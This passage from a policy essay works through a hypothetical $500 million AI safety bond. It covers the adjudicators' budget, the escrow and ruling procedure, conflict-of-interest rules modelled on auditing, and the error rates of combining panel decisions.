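### Applying the terms to the $500 million bond

Suppose the developer promises to keep the filter and the security system running for three years. Before the developer makes the deposit, the nominators choose the panel of twelve and set the adjudicators' budget. The budget below uses round figures for illustration.

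| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three adjudicators at $500,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Ten technical and investigative staff at $400,000 each | $4.0 million |
| Computing and secure offices | $2.0 million |
| Lawyers and administration | $1.5 million |
| Back-checks by a second panel | $2.0 million |
| Reserve for salaries during the employment ban | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$12.0 million** |

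This budget is 2.4% of the bond per year, or $48 million over four years. The developer pays all of it into a trust at the start. If the $500 million bond earned 4% a year in escrow and the developer kept the interest, it would receive $60 million over the three years, more than it paid into the trust. The budget is well below the $30 million a year that Meta promised its Oversight Board, and near the bottom of the range that Koivula and Tlaie would collect from each company.

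Staff may be harder to find than money. Six developers with separate bonds would need sixty technical staff, a sizeable share of a field of only a few hundred people. A shared office could serve all six with fewer staff, with the adjudicators for each bond drawn separately at random.

Once the developer has made the deposit, the nominators draw three adjudicators in public. Their staff can inspect the filter and its logs throughout the three years, without waiting for a complaint. Say that an engineer reports that the filter was off for the first two days after release. The case would then go as follows:

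1. The adjudicators ask the developer for the logs. They decide any dispute over access themselves, with no appeal to the developer's board.
2. If the developer refuses without a good reason, they may assume that the missing records would have counted against it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this rule for AI audits, and financial auditors already have a version of it.
3. The developer sees a draft of the factual findings and can correct errors, but can't negotiate the conclusion.
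4. The adjudicators sign and date their ruling. They keep it sealed while a second panel of three, drawn from the remaining nine members, examines the same evidence.
5. If the two panels agree, the bank holding the deposit pays out or returns it. If they disagree, three more members decide.
6. The adjudicators publish the ruling and decide which trade secrets to remove from it.

The deposit stays in escrow until this process ends, even if the three years have passed. If the case runs past the fourth year, interest on the deposit pays for the staff and investigations. The adjudicators get no extra salary, so they gain nothing from delay.

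A developer would have to accept much tougher terms than it now gives outside evaluators. It might do so to win customers or favourable treatment from regulators, or because a law required it. If no developer would accept such terms, governments and customers would at least know not to rely too heavily on bonds with weaker ones.

### Whether independence costs expertise

Strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues suggest different rules for different roles. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company, while others on the team could own some if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company could take on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

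A bond could use the same division. Adjudicators mainly need to weigh evidence and understand a contract, and judges already settle disputes about drugs and aircraft by relying on expert witnesses. A former employee could explain how the filter worked without voting on whether it met the promise. But a panel of generalists might simply accept what its conflicted expert says. Brundage and colleagues see a similar risk in audits, where the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Hearing experts with different ties, such as one from each side, would also help.

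The historical cases suggest that the main problem was often a failure to act on what was known. Carl Bass understood what was wrong with Enron's accounts, and the thrift supervisor's examiners recorded fault after fault at Washington Mutual. More experts would have made little difference in either case because the people with the power to act didn't use it. S&P is the counterexample, since its ratings stayed poor for some time after the incentive to inflate them had largely gone. Candidates for an AI bond's panel should therefore pass some test of competence before the draw, such as ruling on past cases with known facts.

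### What to do about a bad adjudicator

An adjudicator whom nobody can easily remove might dislike the developer or be bad at the job. The developer would then be stuck with that person for up to four years and could lose $500 million. This fear is reasonable, and it may lead an AI company to refuse to post a bond.

A majority vote limits what one hostile adjudicator can do. The second panel protects against a bad majority, but the rule for combining the two panels' decisions needs careful choice. Suppose each panel misses 20% of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 5% of cases without one, and that the panels' errors are independent.

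- With one panel, the chance of a wrongful clearance is 20% and the chance of a wrongful forfeiture is 5%.
- If both panels must find a breach before the developer loses its money, wrongful forfeitures fall to 0.25%, but wrongful clearances rise to 36%.
- If a third panel decides when the first two disagree, wrongful forfeitures fall to about 0.7% and wrongful clearances to about 10%.

The third arrangement reduces both kinds of error, so the terms above use it. Real panels would reduce error less, because a vaguely worded promise or a missing log could lead all three members to the same mistake.

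Incompetence should count as cause for removal only when it shows in conduct, such as missing deadlines or failing to read the evidence. Otherwise the developer could cite any unwelcome ruling as proof of incompetence. The court that hears the complaint could again draw a replacement by lot from the panel's unused members, so that a developer that got one adjudicator removed would have no say over the next.
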